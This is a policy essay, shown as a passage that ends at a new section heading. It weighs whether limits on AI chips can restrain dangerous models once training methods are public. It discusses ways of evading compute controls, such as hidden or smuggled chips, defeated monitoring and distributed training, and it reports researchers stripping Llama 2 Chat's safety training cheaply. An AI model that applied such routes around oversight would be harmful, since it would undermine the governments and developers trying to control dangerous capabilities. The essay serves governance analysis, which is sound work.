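# Whether scarce computing power still limits dangerous AI once the algorithms are public

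## Why published methods cannot be recalled while chips can be counted

Developers build modern AI models from methods, data and computing power (compute). Compute comes from specialised chips, which governments can count, license and withhold. The methods are ideas, and many are already published. People who expect some future models to be dangerous disagree about how much the scarcity of chips makes up for how easily the methods spread.

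The disagreement grows out of a common account of how AI becomes safe. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives one version. It describes a policy of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems step by step, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next system. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now regards that caution as suited to a world in which powerful AI arrives in one jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement inclines the company to release models unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

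Learning from failure is safe only while people can stop or repair the damage each failure does. They often can when a model runs on its developer's own machines, because the developer can correct it, restrict it to trusted customers or switch it off. No one can restrict or switch off a published technique. It may do no harm when it appears but turn out two years later to make a dangerous model easy to build. Researchers may publish more carefully after that, but they cannot take the technique back from the people who already have it.

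*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. It rates continued progress in algorithms "almost impossible" to reverse, the same as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Losing track of existing chips is rated "difficult" to reverse, and the defeat of monitoring equipment on chips "reversible". These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but the ordering seems right because an inspector can at least look for a chip. The difference is one of degree, though, since Barnett also thinks that hardware scattered widely enough might be impossible to bring back under control in practice.

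Defenders of compute controls reply that a technique has no effect until someone runs it, which for the strongest models takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. If a dangerous ability requires more chips than a paper's readers can get, publication gives them the knowledge but not the ability. A government that came to regret a publication could then still act by controlling the hardware.

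### What goes into a model

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name algorithms, data and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Algorithms are the procedures, including the model's design and the way it learns. Data is the material it learns from, and compute carries out the algorithms' operations on that data. Sastry and colleagues also count the skilled people who bring the three together as an input.

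Better methods or cleaner data can replace some of the compute a developer needs to reach a given ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the field, thinks the name is a bit of a misnomer because better data may account for most of the gain. Effective compute is the compute a developer actually uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods cut the need for compute to a quarter, a developer who uses 10^25 operations gets what would have taken 4 × 10^25 with the old methods. Epoch AI also points out that if such gains are easy to copy, rivals catch up soon after each breakthrough, and people with modest hardware eventually become able to train models that only the largest companies could train before.

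A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training adjusts these weights, starting with pre-training, in which the model processes a very large amount of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

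Training and inference are both measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one recent language model was made, uses the standard approximation that training takes six FLOP per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two of the six pass the token through the network, and the other four work out how to correct the weights. Inference needs only the first two. Training a model with 400 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 FLOP. The trained model then uses 8 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens, or about ten novels' worth of text, which is less than one hundred-millionth of the FLOP used in training.

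Because of that ratio, a model can be very hard to make and fairly easy to use. But Sastry and colleagues observe that most AI compute still goes to inference, because popular services answer so many requests. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

Two newer practices complicate the division. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers, so it needs extra compute each time someone uses it, as well as in training to learn to reason well. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives an early case: DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, for about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But DistilBERT had to have BERT to imitate, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*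 concludes that because distillation depends on a stronger model, it cannot directly advance the most capable models, though it can help their capabilities spread faster.

### Copying a method and holding a chip

Sastry and colleagues write that once someone has downloaded a paper, others can very easily copy and reshare it, even if the original host deletes it. A method also does not wear out, and a thousand laboratories can use it at the same time without slowing each other down.

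Governments and companies try to restrict the spread of ideas with patents, contracts and criminal law, but these work poorly across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Sastry and colleagues mention a further concern, that such rules would bind law-abiding researchers at home but have little effect on foreign or criminal ones.

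A chip can do only a fixed amount of work per second, so whatever one user takes is unavailable to others. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lets owners of its widely used H100 data-centre chip split it into as many as seven separate parts, but each part is correspondingly weaker. Whoever holds the chip can also cut users off, by unplugging it if necessary. This makes chips easier to control than ideas, and their concentrated supply chain helps.

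Outsiders already count AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, including what they rent from other companies. These figures are only estimates and don't record who holds which chip, but nobody could make a similar count of the people who have understood a paper.

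### From operations to chips

Large numbers of FLOP mean little until one turns them into hardware. A convenient unit is the GPU-year, the work that one H100 does in a year. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs.) Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives:

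10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per GPU-year

A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 7,900 GPU-years (using the unrounded figure of 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP per GPU-year). A developer could finish it in a year with 7,900 H100s, or in three months with about 32,000. A single eight-GPU server would need about a thousand years. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that quarter could do the same work in about a day and a half.

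A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which is only about eight GPU-years.

NVIDIA's current specification lists a peak speed of 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second for the 16-bit number format common in training, almost twice the figure used here. That rate relies on sparsity, a feature that gains speed by skipping zeros arranged in a regular pattern. Ordinary training lacks such zeros. At the chip's launch, NVIDIA (2022) gave rates of about 1,000 × 10^12 without sparsity and 2,000 × 10^12 with it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, puts the rate without sparsity at 989 × 10^12, half the currently listed rate. With that value, the 10^26 run takes about 8,000 GPU-years instead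 of 7,900. Training in a coarser 8-bit format, where the chip runs twice as fast, could lower the total.

The 40% figure is less certain. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% on 8,192 H100s, and 38% on 16,384 when training on very long passages. The much smaller run in *Deep Ignorance*, on 128 H100s, reached 56%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% in steady running on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and 18% once restarts are counted, though the B300 is so much faster that 21% of its peak still exceeds 40% of an H100's. The same 10^26 FLOP would take about 15,000 GPU-years on H100s running at 21%, and about 5,700 at 56%. The conversion is accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to distinguish a university's cluster from a leading developer's.

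### Three meanings of "public"

People may mean quite different things when they call an AI method public, and the chips a newcomer still needs differ just as much.

A paper that describes a method reveals less than any other kind of publication. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports how many chips Meta used and how it divided the work among them, but a reader would still be a long way from repeating the run. Someone who starts from a paper has to fill the gaps by experiment, which takes compute, and then pay for the training run. The developers of the most advanced models often disclose less than Meta did.

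A reproducible recipe goes further and provides code, data and settings complete enough for a stranger to run them and get the same result. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on one such open project, nanochat, which now beats GPT-2's score on a standard set of tests after about three hours of training on one server with eight H100s, at a cost of about $73. OpenAI's original run took a week on 32 older chips and cost about $43,000. Many of the improvements came from another open project, so a recipe can keep getting cheaper to run after its author releases it. GPT-2 is a very weak model by present standards. Someone with a recipe for a strong model would still have to pay for a large training run, but would not have to guess how to do it.

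Developers of open-weight models release the trained weights for download, so users don't have to repeat the training run. Barnett puts the weights of the largest such models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it may take only a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one is watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". A limit on training chips doesn't affect weights that have already been released, so only a limit on the chips that run them could restrict their use.

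People can also copy some of a model's abilities when the model isn't public in any of these senses. Customers who can query it over the internet can collect its answers and use them for distillation.

### Three views of the limit

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, expect scarce computing power to keep limiting who can build the most capable models. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, a small number of actors will probably build the most capable ones, and governments can regulate those actors through their compute. Barnett expects the limit to fail if algorithms keep improving unchecked, because a dangerous model would eventually need so little hardware that no government could find it all. The third view is that the limit only delays the spread of dangerous AI. Chip controls would then create a period between when a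 dangerous ability first appears and when many people have it, and their value would depend on how long that period lasts and what people do with it.

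## The case that scarce compute still limits who can build dangerous AI

People who expect the limit to hold argue that the strongest models take so much compute that only a few organisations can build them, and that governments can find and control compute more easily than any other input. They need both claims, because a government gains little from controlling an input that developers can do without.

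Sastry and colleagues base the first claim on what developers have done since 2010. The training compute of notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Chips improved more slowly, with the number of operations a dollar could buy doubling every two to two and a half years, or growing 40- to 90-fold over the same period. Developers got most of the remaining growth by using far more chips. They kept spending because the returns were fairly predictable. Researchers have found across many models that error on the training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern known as scaling laws, although a model's practical abilities are harder to predict.

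OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a 2020 paper, but publication did not quickly enable everyone to build a similar model. The first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had a lot of compute themselves or had large grants from organisations that did.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. They also rate the other inputs and the finished model on these properties, using their own judgement.

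| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power and space. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. The largest data centres cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a grid connection. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image does not show whether its machines are training AI. Still, a large cluster leaves physical traces that a researcher working out a better training method does not.

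Computing power is excludable, meaning that its owner can cut users off. This matters more because most AI developers rent their chips. Hackers may steal computing time, but the owner can expel them after noticing the intrusion. A company that discovers its algorithm has been stolen has no similar remedy.

A regulator can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and the rate at which they exchange data. Skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

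Very few companies can do some of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas data comes from all over the internet. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers in 2020. It depends on machines that print fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. These took decades to develop, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and NVIDIA's excludes Google's TPUs, which now ship in large numbers.

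Sastry and colleagues also explain why a government would want to act before a model exists instead of policing its use. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so regulators could not find every copy, and criminals or hostile states that stole a model would ignore rules about using it. Some harms also spread beyond the place where the model runs, since people can share a pathogen design without the model that produced it.

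### What the defenders of compute controls concede

Controls on compute work best when an ability takes a lot of it, when it is expensive and when training has to happen in a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues accept that all three conditions are slowly weakening. Better methods need fewer operations, a dollar buys more of them, and developers may learn to split one training run across several smaller sites. Nobody knows how far these trends will go.

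Some dangerous models may not need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, or less than about eight GPU-years. A model of that size for designing pathogens would escape rules aimed at the largest training runs. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that rules strict enough to catch it would also restrict harmless models of the same size.

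Changing a finished model can be even cheaper. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They also accept that determined actors might link many gaming chips, smuggle restricted chips or build a separate supply chain.

Compute controls can do harm by exposing private or commercial information or by concentrating power in whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so such rules would leave nearly all computing unaffected. However, the rules would not cover small but dangerous models, which Sastry and colleagues say need other policies.

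People who think scarce compute still limits dangerous AI distinguish between matching a fixed level of ability and surpassing the highest level reached so far. Matching GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model of 2023, takes less compute each year. But as long as larger training runs keep producing more capable models, each year's best model should take more compute than the last, so chip controls should still be able to limit who builds it.

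### What happens when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work this answer out in detail. They start with the money that someone spends on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithms determine how good a model those operations produce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in a longer version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as two functions. An investment *i* buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, and *b* operations give performance *p* = f_a(*b*). Putting one inside the other gives:

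*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)) = f_c(*i*)

They call f_c compute efficiency. It improves over time, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* next year than it does now. Performance here means something we can score directly, such as error in predicting the next word. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, and they may appear abruptly when performance crosses a threshold.

Greater efficiency reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency also raises the performance that a given investment can achieve, which is called the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier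 described both effects for methods that need less data.

The same published method that lets a small laboratory train last year's best model also lets the largest developer train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues follow three groups: large investors who try to advance the state of the art, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and individuals or academics with little compute. At the start, nobody can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach X first, then the secondary actors, and eventually individuals. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that by the time the secondary actors reach X, the large investors may already have a more dangerous capability.

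### An example with three budgets

Suppose that three developers can spend $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion on a training run. With existing methods, three dangerous abilities cost $5 million (A), $500 million (B) and $50 billion (C) to train into a model. These prices are invented. New methods then cut the compute needed to a tenth, so A costs $500,000, B costs $50 million and C costs $5 billion.

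| Budget | Abilities before | Abilities after | Budget that would have done as much before |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | A | $10 million |
| $100 million | A | A and B | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | A and B | A, B and C | $100 billion |

The access effect lets the smallest developer train A and the middle one train B. The performance effect lets the largest train C, which nobody could train before. The largest developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the middle one, because the gain multiplied both developers' totals by ten. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take roughly 15 months.

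Whether everyone gains one ability depends on the prices. If C had cost $200 billion at first, its new price of $20 billion would still be too high for the largest developer. That developer's model would improve, but the middle developer would now have every dangerous ability the largest has. A lead in compute gives early warning of a new dangerous ability only if the leader's extra performance is enough to reach it.

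Pilz and colleagues infer that large investors will usually be the first to encounter dangerous abilities, just as they are the first to encounter useful ones. They allow for exceptions among specialised models, some of which need little compute to train. The original AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about three days. For general-purpose models, they expect a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, restrict laboratory equipment or commission defences. Heim and Pilz think it may sometimes make sense to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

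The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at once and that people can use only the models they train. The longer version relaxes these assumptions, which widens the large investors' lead in some cases and narrows it in others. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the large investors, which increased their lead. Secrecy also helps them stay ahead. OpenAI, for example, published the design of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4. Released or stolen weights narrow the lead because they let people use models they didn't train.

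### How defenders of the view explain DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which roughly matched GPT-4, for $5.6 million. Many people took this as evidence that compute had stopped mattering, but those who think compute still limits who can build dangerous AI saw it as an example of the access effect, in which greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of capability. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimates that ordinary progress in algorithms and hardware should already have cut the cost of the final training run for such a model to about $3 million. The $5.6 million also excludes staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

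Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* why cheaper training has not led the largest developers to buy fewer chips. Efficiency gains "shift the curve" that relates spending to ability, and companies put the savings into training a smarter model because it is worth so much. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also reportedly had substantial resources, including 50,000 chips of NVIDIA's H100 generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a similar handicap. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, quote Liang as saying that the company needed four times the computing power to get comparable results.

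A shortage of compute might still push developers to find better methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, argues that shortage also restricts experiments. It adds that if less compute led to better innovation, poor start-ups would be ahead of companies that have spent over $500 million on chips.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would let them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A new technique closes a gap that large only if it helps smaller developers much more than larger ones. Copying does not clearly do this, because large developers can copy too, and a copier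 still needs perhaps three months for a new training run while the leader advances. Distillation probably does favour smaller developers and may narrow the gap severalfold.

This is decent evidence that large developers will stay ahead, but much weaker evidence that people with less compute will be unable to do serious harm, since DeepSeek reached the level of GPT-4 and then let anyone download the model.

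### What the argument needs to be true

A lead makes people safer only if its holders use it for defence. A developer with the best model could find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, and could run many more copies than an attacker. Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will do enough of this without being paid or required to. Some defences would also need legal permission, such as entering sensitive networks or monitoring private messages for manipulation. A model that its developer cannot control would be poorly suited to defence. And if the leaders slow down to make their models safe, their lead may shrink while the ability to build such models continues to spread.

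Leaders also have to notice dangerous abilities and disclose them. Pilz and colleagues measure the useful warning time from disclosure, so a company that keeps a discovery secret for a year gives others a year less to prepare. A company may also miss the danger altogether, since some abilities come to light only after many people have used a model. Heim and Pilz want governments to require tests for dangerous abilities and reports of worrying results, which would make disclosure depend less on goodwill.

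The most doubtful premise is that a model's danger depends on how it compares with the best models rather than on what it can do. This may be roughly right for hacking, where a defender with a better model can repair flaws first, but it fits biology much less well. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. If A in the example is the ability to design such an agent, the danger becomes widespread when a developer with $1 million can train a model with that ability, and it hardly matters that the largest developer now has C.

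The lead would also shrink if further gains in performance stopped being useful beyond some point. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If that trend continued, a $10 billion model would solve all of them. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then take the $1 million developer from 20% to 40% and the $100 million developer from 60% to 80%, while the $10 billion developer could not improve on these tasks. It could still run more copies of its model than its rivals could, which would help where defence depends on quantity.

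Pilz and colleagues accept that oversight of large clusters and better defensive models may both be inadequate if AI lets individuals cause great harm. In that case, they write, governments may need moratoria on specific areas of research. That would mean trying to restrict knowledge before anyone publishes it.

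## The case that the compute limit will give way

Barnett starts from the strictest chip control proposed in detail and asks how governments could lose it. That control comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. Barnett helped write it and works with the other co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports such a halt, so the two papers aren't independent support for each other.

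### The rules that would have to hold

Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cap is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download.

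Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to match the training limits. They calculate that a permitted cluster of 16 H100s, working in 8-bit format at half its peak speed, would take about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

Everyone could keep running existing models, assuming none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett uses this term for models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, limits on training are not enough. The assumption that none exists may not hold for long. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

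### What governments could undo

Barnett's fifteen ways of losing control fall into four groups, shown here by how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI, or more ability from longer running | Training spread over many small sites; research restrictions fail | |
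| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

Everything in the first column is either a method or a model, and people can copy both. Even if a developer keeps a dangerous model private, its training is hard to undo, because an ordinary training run leaves copies of the weights on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Training across many sites is also a method, yet Barnett rates it only "difficult" to reverse, perhaps because governments could limit its effect, for example by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. But they could also offset algorithmic progress for a while by lowering the training cap, so the boundary between the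 two ratings isn't sharp.

Hardware limits are a poor way to offset advances in algorithms over long periods. If a new method halves the compute that a dangerous model needs, a government can maintain the same protection only by halving both the training cap and the largest cluster it allows. It can't safely relax these limits later, because people will still know the method.

Chip controls can lapse at any time. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department issued broad export rules for chips and model weights in January 2025, then announced within four months that it would rescind them. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of NVIDIA's H200-class chips to approved customers in China. A later government could tighten the rules again and might recover some of the chips, but it could not recover any method published in the meantime. Once a method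 is public, hardware controls have to work continuously to offset its publication.

### How much progress would be enough

As an example, Barnett says compute controls would probably become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Much less progress would be enough to make them infeasible, because people who evade the controls could use more than one consumer GPU.

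Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models would have fallen below the 2023 US reporting threshold. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took the figure as very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute.

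The table shows how much more efficient training would have to become for someone to train a dangerous model on hidden chips in two years. It assumes that 10^26 FLOP is enough, which nobody has shown, and that the chips run at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. It uses the treaty authors' figure of a threefold efficiency gain each year and Epoch AI's faster estimate of sixfold. The consumer PC has a fifth of an H100's speed, which is within the range that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty gives.

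| Hidden hardware | FLOP in two years | Gain needed | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 6 × 10^25 | 1.6-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| 100 H100s | 6 × 10^24 | 16-fold | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 H100s | 10^24 | 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One consumer PC | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8,000-fold | 8.2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues think that governments could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On these numbers, the limit would fail after a gain of between 16-fold and 100-fold, even if progress then stopped for good.

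Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, objected in a reply to backslashN that everything depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He is right, but because the gains compound, even a large error in that estimate changes the date by only a few years. If danger began at 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^26, each wait in the table would grow by about four years at the slower rate and by less than three at the faster one.

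If only a tenfold gain in efficiency remained to be found, a government that located every cluster above 100 chips could keep the limit in place. Scher and colleagues expect much larger gains because people learn from far less data than AI models do. That comparison shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers will find it soon. The waits in the table will also be longer if small training runs don't get the full benefit of every new method or if hidden machines lack enough memory.

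### Why control of chips leads to limits on research

If better methods steadily weaken the chip limit, a government that wants to keep it effective has to slow the development of those methods. At a threefold gain each year, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to stay equally strict. Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps, which give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need little compute from the start, and then no limit on chips would help. Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

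Researchers need chips for experiments, but Barnett's earlier *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on chips would slow research dramatically, and that governments would probably need laws too.

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover training across many small sites and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list.

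Scher describes 28 ways to check or support compliance, and some of them depend on control of chips. Someone who secretly found a better method on a few chips would want a large cluster to make full use of it. Inspectors who read the training code at large data centres could notice an unfamiliar method. For projects that stay entirely in secret data centres, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

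Imperfect enforcement could still be useful. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At the threefold annual rate, the 100-fold gain in the table would take 4.2 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, it would take 42 to 420 years. I put little weight on the upper figure, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

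AI systems that can do research themselves would weaken the restrictions further. They are easy to copy and harder to find than people, and a secret project that had them would need chips but no human experts.

The restrictions would have drawbacks even if they worked. Researchers could go to prison, and governments might interview them, give them lie-detector tests and monitor their work devices. Scher warns that officials could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and risk exposing secrets, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* broadly supports being able to restrain AI, but names concentrated power and losing ground to authoritarian regimes as central worries.

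American law has a precedent for restricting dangerous technical information. Since 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons has been secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates free speech. AI research would be harder to police than a weapons programme because it needs relatively few chips.

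### Weapons that never needed much compute

Gupta and Reddie object to compute limits for a different reason. They think policymakers came to treat compute as a measure of danger partly because it was convenient. Scaling laws made compute look like the decisive input, and it suited export controls, which agencies write as numerical thresholds and enforce by licensing shipments. Fears about biological weapons and cyberattacks prompted the 2023 executive order, but it applied to models based on the number of operations used to train them.

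Some military systems use far less computing power than any such threshold. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on NVIDIA Jetson Orin computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Gupta and Reddie also point to *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The compute limit never applied in either case, so neither needs a better algorithm to get around it.

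These examples are a strong reason not to use training compute to measure military danger in general. They are weaker evidence against Barnett, whose main concern is general-purpose systems that could cause a catastrophe or help build a system that could. A drone's targeting model can kill people, but it can't design a more capable AI system.

Gupta and Reddie would regularly update tests of whether AI systems can do tasks such as finding software flaws or designing toxic molecules. They would keep export thresholds but set them from the test results. If the tests showed that a cluster of mid-range GPUs could automate the discovery of software flaws, the Commerce Department would have to update its limits immediately. That would make the thresholds more accurate, but it would also lead to Barnett's problem, because mid-range chips are much more common and harder to withhold.

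### Why the critics still rely on chips

Defenders of compute controls can fairly reply that their critics have not found a better input to control. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can predict those confidently before training, so they use compute instead. Barnett recommends that governments track existing chips, keep chip manufacture concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, follow what AI systems can do and pursue diplomacy. These steps are meant to impose little burden today, and restrictions on research would impose more. But none of them would slow algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse. A government that followed the recommendations would be better prepared to control chips, but algorithmic progress would keep shortening the period in which controlling chips was enough.

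*Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, by contrast relies on the compute limit while making all AI research public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that countries would see each other's research and could agree to ban whatever worried them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of the plan's authors, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

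Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total. One per cent of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would equal about 20,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months. The chips would be much less useful if they were scattered among many owners, but a state that hid them in one place could also use every published method to train models on them.

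*Plan A* includes a response if the deal collapses. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could use kill switches to destroy the chips the other had added since the agreement began. Countries would still know the methods, so the time gained would depend on how quickly they could replace the chips and how few they needed by then.

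## The case that controlling compute delays the spread of AI without stopping it

Defenders and critics of compute controls agree that any given AI ability gets cheaper to train over time, so limiting chips at least delays its spread. MIT researchers have worked out much of the arithmetic of that delay in two papers.

### Why a small budget catches up

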